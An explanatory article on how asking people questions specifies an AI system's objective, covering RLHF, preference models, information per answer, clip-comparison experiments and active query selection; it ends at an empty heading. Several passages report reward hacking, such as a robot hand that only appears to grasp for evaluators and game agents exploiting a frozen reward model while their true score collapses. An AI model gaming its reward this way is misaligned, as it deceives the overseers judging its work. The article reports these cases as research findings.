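# Asking people questions to specify an AI system's objective: what makes query interfaces effective

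## How answers to questions can specify an objective

An AI system's objective is what people want the system to achieve. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, designers usually write the objective as a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and the system learns to act in ways that raise the score. In chess, for example, the rule can give one point for a win and nothing for a loss. Nobody has managed to write such a rule for most of what people want from a machine, so developers ask people questions and build the reward function from their answers.

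Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two chatbot replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one acknowledges that the situation is stressful, suggests a single practice run and advises picking one or two points for the audience to remember. Most people know within seconds which reply they would rather get, but writing that preference as a formula is much harder. A bonus for sympathetic words would favour effusive replies that give no help, a bonus for practical tips would favour overlong lists, and a balance that suited the nervous speaker would be wrong for someone asking how to reset a router. Lambert argues that human answers are valuable in large part because telling a good reply from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

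Hand-written rules also go wrong in ways their writers did not foresee. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) mentions agents that quit a game early because staying in lost them points, and agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal. A designer could show the system what to do instead of scoring it, but a system that learns by imitation struggles to outdo the person it copies. People also often fail to demonstrate the behaviour they want from a machine (a driver who speeds may still want a cautious self-driving car). Answering a question is easier because they only have to look and judge.

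### The feedback loop

The usual way to turn such judgements into an objective is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into three steps, which developers repeat.

The loop starts with a system that can already do something, typically a language model trained on web text. Developers have it write two replies to the same prompt, then show both to a person and ask them to compare the two. The question and everything shown with it make up a query. The person answering is the respondent, who may be a paid labeller, a study participant or an ordinary user. The recorded answer is a label. Casper and colleagues write the label as a function of the person, the examples shown and random noise, so the same person might answer the same query differently another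 time.

Developers then fit a reward model to the labels. This is a second model, usually a copy of the language model retrained to output a single number. Developers adjust it until it scores the replies that respondents chose above the ones they rejected. It can then score replies that no person has seen, which makes the scheme practical because the system can train on far more replies than people could label.

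In the third step, the reward model takes the place of the missing formula. The system writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Casper and colleagues report that without this penalty, language models often learn to produce nonsense that scores well.

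Then the developers ask again. After training, the system writes replies unlike those the respondents judged, and a reward model is least reliable on unfamiliar material. Labels on the new replies correct the reward model. Developers who wait too long between rounds let the system drift toward replies whose scores mean little, but if they ask too soon, they don't make full use of the labels they already have. Christiano and colleagues popularized this loop in 2017 with comparisons of short video clips.

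RLHF is now one of several stages of training. In Lambert's account, developers first train a model on example conversations so that it follows instructions. They use RLHF and related methods for qualities that are hard to quantify, such as tone, and reinforcement learning with automatic checks for results that a program can verify, as in mathematics. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the chosen and rejected replies. This method, called direct preference optimisation, relies on the same assumption about how choices relate to rewards, so it has most of the same problems with labels.

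### From choices to scores

A label records only that someone took A over B, while a reward model has to output numbers. The bridge between them is a preference model: an assumed rule by which a person's underlying values produce their answers. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a hidden reward r and sets

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The chance that a respondent chooses A over B depends only on how far A's reward exceeds B's. That chance is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when A's is higher by 1, 88% when it is higher by 2, and 95% when it is higher by 3. If B's reward is higher by 1, it is 27%. Respondents therefore often choose the worse reply when the two are nearly equal, but seldom when one is good and the other is terrible.

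The formula can also estimate the gap between two options from people's answers. If 73 of 100 respondents prefer A to B, the best estimate of the gap is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is about 1. If 73 of 100 also prefer B to C, then A should lead C by about 2, and the model predicts that 88 of 100 would prefer A to C, even though nobody was asked to compare those two.

A reward model for text does this on a larger scale, with a neural network computing r from the words. Developers adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the total of a penalty, −log P, for each label. If the network's reward for A is 1 higher than for B, a label for A adds a penalty of 0.31 and a label for B adds 1.31, so labels the network considered unlikely change it most. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which sets out a theory of deep learning, describes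 this as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only the differences matter, adding 100 to every reward leaves every probability unchanged, and a score of 7 means nothing on its own. The same work recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons, whether its probabilities match how often people make each choice, and how the system behaves after training on it.

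*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model. The model assumes that preferences are transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It also assumes that a single number captures these preferences, that only the difference in reward affects the choice, and that answers to different pairs are independent and don't depend on who is answering. Real data often violate these assumptions, and other preference models relax one or another of them.

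Under Bradley–Terry, an even split of votes means that two options are about equally good, which assumes that respondents looked closely enough to notice any difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates pairs that are "hard because close" from pairs that are "hard because hidden". In a hidden pair, one of two fluent answers might contain an error that takes ten minutes to find, and respondents who have only one minute will mostly guess. Xing multiplies the true reward gap by an attention factor, which differs from query to query, and adds a term for habits such as favouring a familiar format. If attention is zero and habits play no part, the votes look like a tie, however large the true gap. Collecting more votes does not resolve the ambiguity, because a large gap judged with little attention can produce the same percentages as a small gap judged with full attention.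 Even when the developer knows how much attention respondents give, halving it roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which option is better.

### Older roots

Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) places it in a line of work from Thurstone (1927) to Luce (1959) and Plackett (1975). The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to whole rankings.

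Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the idea that preferences are quantities back to the advice in the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 to weigh a good or an evil together with its probability. They follow the idea through Bentham to Ramsey's *Truth and Probability* of 1931. In the 1940s von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some numerical utility. Decision analysts turned this into an interview technique. An analyst might ask a patient to choose between living with a condition and an operation that cures with probability p and otherwise kills, and vary p until the patient finds the two options equally good. If that happens at p = 0.9, the condition has a utility of 0.9 on a scale from death at 0 to full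 health at 1. Asking questions like these to learn what people want is called preference elicitation.

Economists instead infer a person's goals from their choices, an approach called revealed preference. Casper and colleagues trace RLHF to this theory. The theory fits RLHF imperfectly, because a shopper has to live with a bad choice, while a labeller comparing replies to a stranger's question does not. Lambert and colleagues add that RLHF also relies on the theory's assumption that all preferences can be measured. A minority of economists doubt this assumption because, they argue, people have preferences about their own preferences and about one another's. Two research groups independently introduced comparisons to reinforcement learning in 2011, before the name RLHF existed.

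### How little one answer carries

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most 1 bit. Picking the best of N options carries at most log2(N) bits, or 3 bits for eight options. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves this bound for the related case of choosing among finished training runs. A full ranking of four options has 24 possible outcomes, so it carries at most log2(24) ≈ 4.6 bits. It contains six pairwise comparisons but carries less than 6 bits because some of them follow from others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, then A must rank above C.

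Each answer provides only a small part of the information needed to rank many replies. Ranking 100 replies means identifying one of 100 factorial possible orders, which takes about 525 bits. A comparison between two replies provides at most one bit, so the ranking requires at least 525 comparisons, even if respondents make no mistakes.

People make mistakes when they answer, which lowers the maximum information an answer can provide. Suppose a system knows that the rewards of A and B differ by 1 but has no idea which is better. A respondent who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks the better one 73% of the time, so a single answer yields only about 0.16 bit. If the gap is 3, the answer yields about 0.72 bit. This expected reduction in uncertainty is the query's information gain, which some robots calculate to choose their next question.

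Training can also discard information that respondents have supplied. Lambert describes an early interface at the AI company Anthropic where people compared two replies on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. Each answer could carry up to three bits, but for training the developers kept only which reply the person preferred, which is at most one bit.

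Richer queries take longer to answer. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the time each answer takes with the number of answers needed for a simple task, teaching a program to tell words with a positive connotation from words with a negative one. They timed people recruited online on the two richer kinds of query, and used simulated respondents built from human ratings of the words to count how many answers the program needed.

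| Query | Possible answers | Most bits | Seconds per answer | Answers to reach 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 2 | 1 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 min |
| Pick the most positive (or most negative) of four words and label it | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 min |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 120 | 6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 min |

The last column multiplies the two before it. Ranking cut the number of answers by 85% and the time by 42%, and picking one word out of four was slightly quicker still. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore propose choosing queries by expected bits per second. On that measure, the best option in their interface was ranking ten words at once. When they repeated the calculation with different response times, picking one word out of two was best, so the best query depends on the interface as much as on the form of the question.

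### Three meanings of label quality

Agreement is the easiest kind of quality to measure, because it only requires giving two people the same query and comparing their answers. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates between 63% and 77% from three language model projects. Two people choosing at random between two options would agree 50% of the time.

Labels are accurate when they match a known truth, but people can agree on inaccurate labels. In an experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, labellers judged flat images of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which the labellers could not distinguish from reaching for it. More labellers looking at the same images would probably have approved too. People can also disagree without being inaccurate. When two groups want different things, a split vote accurately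 reflects what they want, but the usual reward model treats the split as noise and learns the larger group's preference.

A developer ultimately cares whether labels are useful, that is, whether they lead to the objective the system should learn. A label can be useful without identifying a correct answer. Lambert notes that when both replies in a pair are wrong, the model can still learn from a sound judgement of which is less wrong.

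Accurate answers are not necessarily useful either, as an example from Xing shows. Three replies have true rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and respondents attend more closely to some pairs than to others. In one version of the example, A beats B with 60% of the votes, A beats C with 60%, and B beats C with 88%. The majority is right on every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair ranks B above A, because the fitted order then follows total wins. With 100 votes per pair, A gets 60 + 60 = 120 wins and B gets 40 + 88 = 128, so a system trained on these votes would learn to prefer the second-best reply.

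Xing looked for traces of this in real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from anonymous chatbots. In 15,001 decisive votes on 32 models, no single set of scores could account for 4.2% of the variation in the pairwise results, compared with an average of 2.5% expected from chance alone. The excess is statistically solid but very small, a loss of about 0.003 bit per comparison. Xing also grants that pooling different voters and prompts could cause it without any lapse of attention. One score per chatbot seems to summarize these votes well, but that is less reassuring for queries with hidden errors, where the votes themselves may be wrong and pooled results would not reveal it.

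### Four tests for a way of asking

A query interface can be judged on four criteria. The first is information per answer, given in bits where someone has calculated it. The second is effort, meaning the seconds and concentration an answer requires from the respondent. The third is error, meaning how far the answers depart from what the respondent would say after carefully considering all the relevant facts. The fourth is fidelity, meaning how well the learned objective matches what the person wants.

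An interface can lose fidelity even when respondents make no error in reporting what they see. Casper and colleagues give an example with two kinds of action. Evaluators always see kind A as worth 1. They see kind B as worth 10 on 40% of occasions, and on the other 60% they overlook its value and see it as worth 0. When asked which is better, they choose A 60% of the time, and a reward model fitted to those choices steers the system toward A, even though the average value they saw in B was 4. This happens because a comparison records which option they preferred but not by how much.

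Asking people to score examples, rather than compare them, would show how much better they think one is than another. But according to Casper and colleagues, scoring takes more mental effort than comparing, people are often unsure how to quantify success, different respondents use the scale inconsistently, and the order of the examples affects the scores.

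## Comparing short video clips to train a reward model

The experiments that made RLHF widely known relied on comparisons partly because people have trouble with scoring. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used people's judgements of short video clips to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games.

Most of the tasks already had a built-in score, which the researchers hid from the system and used to check what it had learned. To hide it, they blacked out the points display in the Atari games. They also let a robot's attempt continue after it fell over, because if attempts end when the robot falls, the system can learn from that alone that falling is bad.

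### What the contractors saw and answered

The respondents were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They saw two clips side by side, each one to two seconds long, and could answer that the left was better, the right was better, the two were tied, or they couldn't tell. The instructions were to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw, ignoring, for instance, whether one player had more lives left. A short guide defined "better" for each task. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, moving to the right mattered most, and height only settled near-ties. Contractors also had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it, since a short clip means little to someone who has never played.

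An average answer took three to five seconds. Christiano and colleagues compromised on the shortest clips for which answering time grew roughly in line with length, because people needed a while just to understand the situation in a very short clip. Longer clips gave the system more information per answer but less per frame. After trying single frames on the robot tasks, the researchers concluded that they would have needed far more comparisons to get the same results.

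### From clips to rewards

The reward model assigns a reward to each moment of a clip. To predict an answer, the system adds up the rewards within each clip and puts the two totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. If the left clip totals 3 and the right one 1, the predicted chance of "left" is 88%. The person doesn't say which moment made the left clip better, so the system has to infer this from many clips that share some moments and differ in others. A tie trains the model toward a 50% prediction, and the researchers discarded every "can't tell" answer. Some researchers think people judge how far a behaviour falls short of the best one available, rather than adding up rewards.

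Christiano and colleagues made one change to the Bradley–Terry formula. The plain formula treats mistakes as very unlikely when one clip is much better than the other, but a tired contractor can press the wrong key on any pair. They therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, split evenly between the two clips. This changes the predicted chance from P to 0.9P + 0.05, which stays between 5% and 95%. If the clips' totals differ by 10 and the contractor picks the worse one by accident, the penalty for that label is about 10 under the plain formula and about 3 under the adjusted one, so a single mistake distorts the rewards much less.

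The researchers trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random resampling of the labels, and averaged their outputs. They also used the ensemble to choose queries. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, had each model predict the answer to each pair, and sent the contractors the pairs on which the predictions varied most. A contractor's answer will probably improve the models little if all three already predict the same clip will win, but if they disagree, at least one is wrong and the answer can help correct it.

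### Labels, hours and results

On eight simulated robot tasks, a system trained with 700 human labels per task nearly matched one trained on the true reward. The seven Atari games used 5,500 labels each, and the results were more mixed. Each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reports that a person had to review around 0.1% of the system's behaviour.

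Christiano and colleagues repeated the tasks with simulated labels from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true score. On the robot tasks, a human label was usually worth between half and one simulated label. On most of the Atari games, human labels worked as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. The researchers suspected that human labels did worse because people made mistakes, contractors disagreed with each other, and labelling came in bursts that left parts of the training with few labels.

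In two tasks, systems learned better from people's comparisons than from the task's own reward. For Ant, a four-legged robot, contractors had instructions to prefer clips where it stood upright, and this proved more useful for training than the official reward's bonus for staying upright. In the racing game Enduro, a learner exploring at random rarely passes a car and so rarely earns anything. Contractors gave credit for any progress towards passing, and the system they trained outperformed the same algorithm trained on the game's score. These results are only suggestive, because each human result comes from a single training run, and one of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the robot tasks.

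The best-known result is a backflip, a task with no built-in score. A simulated robot called Hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. In that time the robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which worked but produced a much less elegant flip. They taught another robot to run on one leg with 800 comparisons, and a car in the game Enduro to keep level with the traffic with about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and judged success by watching, so the backflip is better evidence of what the method can do for someone who knows exactly what they want than of what contractors could teach.

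Christiano and colleagues also tested whether a system learns better from comparisons or from scores by replacing the comparisons with each clip's true total reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the totals varied so widely that a network struggled to predict them. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better. The scores came from the simulator, so the test did not include the inconsistency of human ratings, which was the main reason for preferring comparisons.

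### Choosing clips by disagreement

The evidence is weak that choosing the pairs on which the reward models disagree works better than choosing pairs at random. When Christiano and colleagues switched to random pairs, performance improved on some tasks. They called their rule a crude approximation and said they would ideally choose queries by the expected value of the answer. The following year Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found that using the ensemble's estimates to choose clips was no better than choosing at random and slowed training, so they went back to random clips and a single reward model.

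One likely reason is that three networks trained on nearly the same labels soon agree. *PB²* (2025), which trains a varied population of agents instead of one, reports that ensembles lose their diversity quickly and produce little variety in behaviour. The rule can then only choose among similar clips. Disagreement is also a poor guide to how useful an answer will be, because the models may disagree about something that hardly affects the task, or about two clips too similar for a person to tell apart.

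Recent tests had similar results. In *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from teachers who want different things, picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger brought only a modest gain over random pairs. How much behaviour each query covered mattered significantly more. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a related rule on language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The rule picked the prompts on which the model's replies were least predictable, then the pairs of replies with the largest gap in implied reward. The gain over random pairs was negligible, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The rule did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, which lost much of its general ability in some runs with random pairs. AI judges supplied all the labels and the study tested only one rule, so it doesn't settle whether selecting pairs works better than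 random choice with human respondents.

Even so, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that ensemble disagreement remains the most common way to choose queries by uncertainty, because more exact methods such as information gain take a lot of computation on large networks. *UBP2* (2026) also uses ensemble disagreement, but adds it to the predicted preference when ranking pairs. Christiano and colleagues had already noted that reducing the number of labels further would save little money, since at the US minimum wage the labels for an Atari game cost about $36 and the computing about $25.

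### What the clips left out

A reward model can only learn about what its respondents can see. The official rewards for the robot tasks include a penalty for using too much force at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because force isn't visible in a video, so contractors couldn't have taught it. On the Atari game Q*bert, the system trained on human labels never got past the first level, and the researchers suspected that the short clips were too confusing to judge.

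The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object was a more troubling case, because the contractors were not confused and nothing in their labels would have revealed the problem. Once someone had noticed it, the fix was simple. OpenAI drew thick white lines in the scene to make depth easy to judge, and the learning algorithm could stay the same because the fault was in the picture.

Respondents also can't judge behaviour that the system hasn't produced yet. In another test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training. The reward model captured only part of the task, and pursuing that part led the system to behave strangely. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which produced endless rallies. Leike and colleagues attribute this to the reward model overrating situations that no one had judged.

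### Exploiting a finished reward model

Failures like the rallies can also happen when the reward model has finished training, as Ibarz and colleagues found in experiments on nine Atari games. They combined comparisons with demonstrations by an expert player, which typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level. They then froze the reward models from their most successful runs and trained new players on them from scratch. The new players did not do significantly better in any game than players trained alongside a changing reward model, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where they found loopholes that raised their predicted reward while their real score collapsed.

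Part of the explanation is timing. The learned rewards matched the true score well over long stretches of play but less well from moment to moment, and in some games a player could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong time. When labelling continued during training, respondents soon saw clips of each new trick and marked it down, so the loopholes didn't last. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen, although scores sometimes dipped temporarily when the labels were noisy. This protection depends on respondents recognising the trick, which is easier in an Atari game than it was with the robot hand.

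Most of these runs used simulated labels. When real people answered, between 5% and 10% of the labels were mistaken, which made little difference except in Montezuma's Revenge. A bigger problem was that the contractors wanted something other than the game's score. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the player sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which don't lower the score, and the player became passive. They also favoured clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, although they had been instructed to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. They may have meant this as encouragement, but it trapped the player in repetitive behaviour that made no progress.

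Another problem was that the labels did not record how strongly people preferred one clip over the other. Ibarz and colleagues note that comparing rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 and 100. The model can learn the difference only if it happens to see other pairs that link the three values. In the submarine game Seaquest, the labels did not show how much more bringing a full load of divers to the surface was worth than shooting enemies, which was one reason the player never learned to surface.

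### Asking about behaviour that has not happened

With ordinary clip comparisons, a system has to do something bad before anyone can label it as bad. This is harmless in Pong but can be dangerous in a car. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method called ReQueST, which asks about simulated behaviour instead. The system first learns a model of its environment that can predict what would follow from any action. It then uses this model to generate a sequence of events, and asks the user to mark each step as good, neutral or unsafe.

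ReQueST composes its queries in four ways. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* describes what each produced in a car-racing game:

| What the method looks for | Why ask about it | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Most disagreement among reward models | The answer is likely to change the model | Drove to the edge of the road and slowed down |
| Highest predicted reward | To catch bad behaviour that the model rates highly | Drove along the road and made a turn |
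| Lowest predicted reward | To check what the model treats as unsafe | Left the road as fast as possible |
| Least like earlier queries | To cover behaviour that no one has judged | Stayed still |

The second row addresses the loopholes that Ibarz and colleagues found. Searching for whatever the reward model scores highest tends to reveal its mistakes, and the user can correct them before any system acts on them.

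A query chosen only to be informative can be impossible or meaningless. ReQueST therefore maximises J + λ log p, where J is the query's expected usefulness, p is the sequence's probability under the model of the environment, and λ sets the balance between them, with a high λ keeping queries realistic. Reddy and colleagues found that the best setting depended on the task. A middle value worked best for recognising handwritten digits, while fully realistic queries worked best for the racing game.

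Their clearest result came from a navigation task. In training, the agent started near its goal in one corner of a map, with a trap in the opposite corner. In the test, it started near the trap. Agents trained on their own behaviour had almost never visited the trap, and 75% of their test runs failed. ReQueST could generate queries about any point on the map, learned to recognise every unsafe position without visiting one, and never entered the trap. However, Reddy and colleagues had designed the task to favour unrestricted queries, and asking about random points on the map also worked, but more slowly. All their users were simulated and answered from the true rule, so these results don't show how well people would answer strange queries.

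In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena, in one version without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that the system could learn to simulate it. Contractors spent another 10 hours judging the simulated videos, drawing a curve over each one to show how well things were going at every moment instead of picking labels. In the version with the edge, training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and most of the remaining falls happened while contractors were exploring.

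The agent ate two of the three apples on average. The researchers also had to add a hand-written bonus for eating an apple. They had told contractors to draw the curve higher as the agent got closer to an apple, so an agent trained on those curves alone would get the most reward by walking up to one and standing there. The method's main drawback is the 160 hours it requires. It needs a good simulation before it can generate useful questions. It also needs users who can judge what they are shown, and Reddy and colleagues doubted that users could do this for tasks as long and complicated as running a public transport system.

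### Comparing groups of clips

ReQueST changes what people see, but the system still decides what to ask. In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) argues that researchers have treated the interface as an implementation detail even though it affects the quality of the feedback. An earlier paper, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025), describes an alternative to clip pairs in which respondents see all the current behaviours at once and choose which to compare.

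The left half of the respondent's screen shows a circular chart. Each segment of the inner ring is one clip, and the outer rings combine similar clips into larger and larger groups. Grey lines mark suggested comparisons, on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees, and coloured lines mark comparisons already made. The respondent clicks on two groups, watches their clips side by side in the right half, moves or removes any that don't belong, and says which group is better. The chart doesn't show the predicted rewards, to avoid influencing the answer.

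The system turns each answer into several comparisons between two clips. If a group of five loses to a group of eight, there are 40 possible pairs, but the system samples only eight, enough for every clip to appear at least once. When Kompatscher and colleagues used all the pairs, the robots often got stuck on mediocre behaviour. The researchers also wanted respondents to make less obvious comparisons. Someone teaching a robot to walk could spend the whole session saying that standing is better than lying on the ground, and the robot would learn to stand still. The respondent also needs to say that crawling forward is better than lying still.

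Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning tried both interfaces on Hopper, giving 21 minutes of feedback on each. The robots trained through the group interface reached a mean reward of 1043, against 648 for pairs, and did better in seven of the ten sessions. Participants produced 86.7% more comparisons with groups, and 10.8% of the group comparisons disagreed with the true reward, against 12.8% with pairs. The researchers say that ten people are too few for the difference in reward to be statistically significant. The number of comparisons also somewhat overstates the group interface's advantage, because eight pairs sampled from one answer are not eight separate judgements.

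A simulation helps separate the effect of comparing groups from the effect of letting the user choose them freely. With 400 simulated answers on each of six tasks, groups picked by the system did better than pairs, but not significantly. Groups picked by a simulated user did significantly better than pairs. When the researchers allowed each method the same number of resulting comparisons, the groups picked by the system did worse than pairs, so their earlier advantage had come from producing more comparisons. The groups picked by the user still did better than pairs, though no longer significantly. The simulated user knew the true reward of every group when deciding what to compare, while a person looking at the chart can only estimate it.

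Shi writes that the interface lowers the mental load by showing earlier comparisons, but the participants found it harder to use than plain pairs. The participant whose robot scored highest could make more comparisons at once and choose better videos with groups, but said pairs were quicker and less demanding. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend the group interface for trained, attentive users with fewer than 200 behaviours per round. They warn that a careless user can produce bad labels faster with it.

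## Robots that choose which question to ask

Christiano and colleagues could use 700 answers for each robot task because they paid contractors to give them. A household robot has to learn from its owner, who will soon tire of questions, so its choice of questions matters much more. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that clears plates from a kitchen table and needs to know how fast to move. At the start, every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. To try to halve the range with one question, the robot shows its owner one movement at 4.9 metres per second and another at 5.1, and asks which is better. The owner can't see a difference and has to guess, so the answer doesn't help the robot narrow the range.

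### Known features, unknown weights

Bıyık and colleagues assume that a designer has already listed the features that might matter. In their driving simulator, these are how closely the car keeps to the centre of a lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from another car. The reward for a drive is a weighted sum:

reward = w1 × feature 1 + w2 × feature 2 + …

The robot can measure the features of any behaviour, so it only has to learn their weights. A neural network trained on clips has to learn the features as well as their weights, which is one reason it needs hundreds or thousands of labels. With four known features, a few dozen answers can be enough. But the robot can't learn a weight for any feature the designer left out.

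The robot keeps a probability for every possible set of weights, called its belief, rather than a single best guess. After each answer, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer, which it takes from the Bradley–Terry formula, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This shifts probability toward the sets of weights that made the answer likely.

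The robot must still choose which two behaviours to show next. Finding the best sequence of questions takes too much computation, so the robot looks only one question ahead.

### Why volume removal favours identical options

Volume removal, a popular method at the time, scores a query by how much probability it is expected to eliminate. Before a question, the probabilities in the belief add up to 1. Multiplying each one by the chance of the person's answer under that objective makes the total smaller, and the volume removed is the drop in that total before rescaling.

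This sounds sensible, but Bıyık and colleagues proved that the method gives its highest possible score to a query with identical options. For two options, the proof takes a few steps:

1. Let p be the chance that the respondent picks the left option, averaged over the whole belief.
2. If the respondent picks left, the multiplication leaves a total of p and removes 1 − p. If they pick right, it leaves 1 − p and removes p.
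3. Left comes up with probability p and right with probability 1 − p, so the expected removal is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).
4. This is largest when p is one half, where it equals 0.5.
5. When the two options are identical, every respondent picks left half the time, whatever their weights. So p is one half and the query gets the maximum score.

The same argument works for any number of options K, where the maximum is 1 − 1/K.

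An answer to such a query halves the probability of every set of weights, so after rescaling, the robot's belief is exactly what it was before. This shared loss raises the query's score under volume removal, although the robot learns only when some sets of weights lose a larger share of their probability than others. According to Bıyık and colleagues, the method had worked in practice only because the search usually failed to find the highest-scoring query, and the pair it settled on was often more informative.

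### Two kinds of uncertainty

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain, the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty about the weights. They show that it can be written as a difference:

information gain = the robot's uncertainty about the answer − the respondent's own uncertainty, averaged over the belief

Both terms are in bits. If an answer has probability p, the uncertainty is −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p), which is 1 bit when p is 1/2 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. A good query therefore has an answer that the robot can't predict but the respondent would give with little hesitation.

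Suppose the robot has only two hypotheses, that its owner is cautious or that its owner is in a hurry, and assigns each a probability of one half. It could ask any of three questions.

| | Query A | Query B | Query C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a cautious owner picks left | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Chance that a hurried owner picks left | 50% | 5% | 95% |
| Average chance of left | 50% | 50% | 95% |
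| Volume removal score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.095 |
| Robot's uncertainty | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.29 bit |
| Respondent's uncertainty | 1 bit | 0.29 bit | 0.29 bit |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.71 bit | 0 |

Query A might show two nearly identical movements, and the answer would leave the robot's belief about whether its owner is cautious at 50/50. Query B might show a slow movement and a fast one. If the owner picks the slow one, the probability of "cautious" rises to 95%. Query C is as easy to answer as B, but the robot would learn nothing from it, because both kinds of owner would give the same answer. Ensemble disagreement would also reject A and C, since the two hypotheses make the same prediction about each. Volume removal can't tell A from B, because it uses only the average probability of each answer.

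Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal, at least with the simple rewards in these experiments. It also needs no separate bonus for easy questions, because hard questions produce random answers, which carry little information.

However, the robot calculates the respondent's uncertainty from a preference model and never measures it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a question counts as easy whenever the two options' rewards are far apart. If the difference is large but hard to see, as with the hidden errors Xing describes, the robot will treat the question as easy even though the respondent is guessing. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as its model of the person.

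### When to stop asking

Questions become less useful as the robot learns. In the example, query B yields 0.71 bit the first time. If the owner picks the slow movement, a second question of the same kind yields only 0.17 bit. After another cautious answer, a third question yields 0.01 bit.

Bıyık and colleagues therefore give each query a penalty, based for example on the time it takes to answer, and subtract it from the information gain. The robot asks the query with the highest result and stops when every result is negative. With a penalty of 0.1 bit per question, the robot in the example asks twice and then stops. Someone still has to decide how many bits to subtract for each minute of the owner's time. The researchers set the penalty using 100 simulated users and tested the rule on 100 others. The robot stopped asking close to the best moment in all four environments.

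The argument for the rule is that later questions can't be expected to yield more than the best one available now. This is true of a list of questions fixed in advance, but it can fail when the robot picks each question based on the previous answer. Suppose every available question yields 0.5 bit and carries a penalty of 0.6. Under the rule, the robot stops. But if it could use the answer to one question to choose a follow-up that yields 0.9 bit, the two together would yield 1.4 bits for a total penalty of 1.2.

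For a related reason, the researchers also withdrew the 2019 paper's claim that choosing one question at a time is guaranteed to come close to the best possible sequence. In a follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), Bıyık, Losey and colleagues wrote that information gain has no such guarantee, because an earlier answer can make a later question more valuable. Volume removal has a guarantee, but only for the volume it removes, which is a poor measure of how much the robot learns.

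### Results with simulated and real respondents

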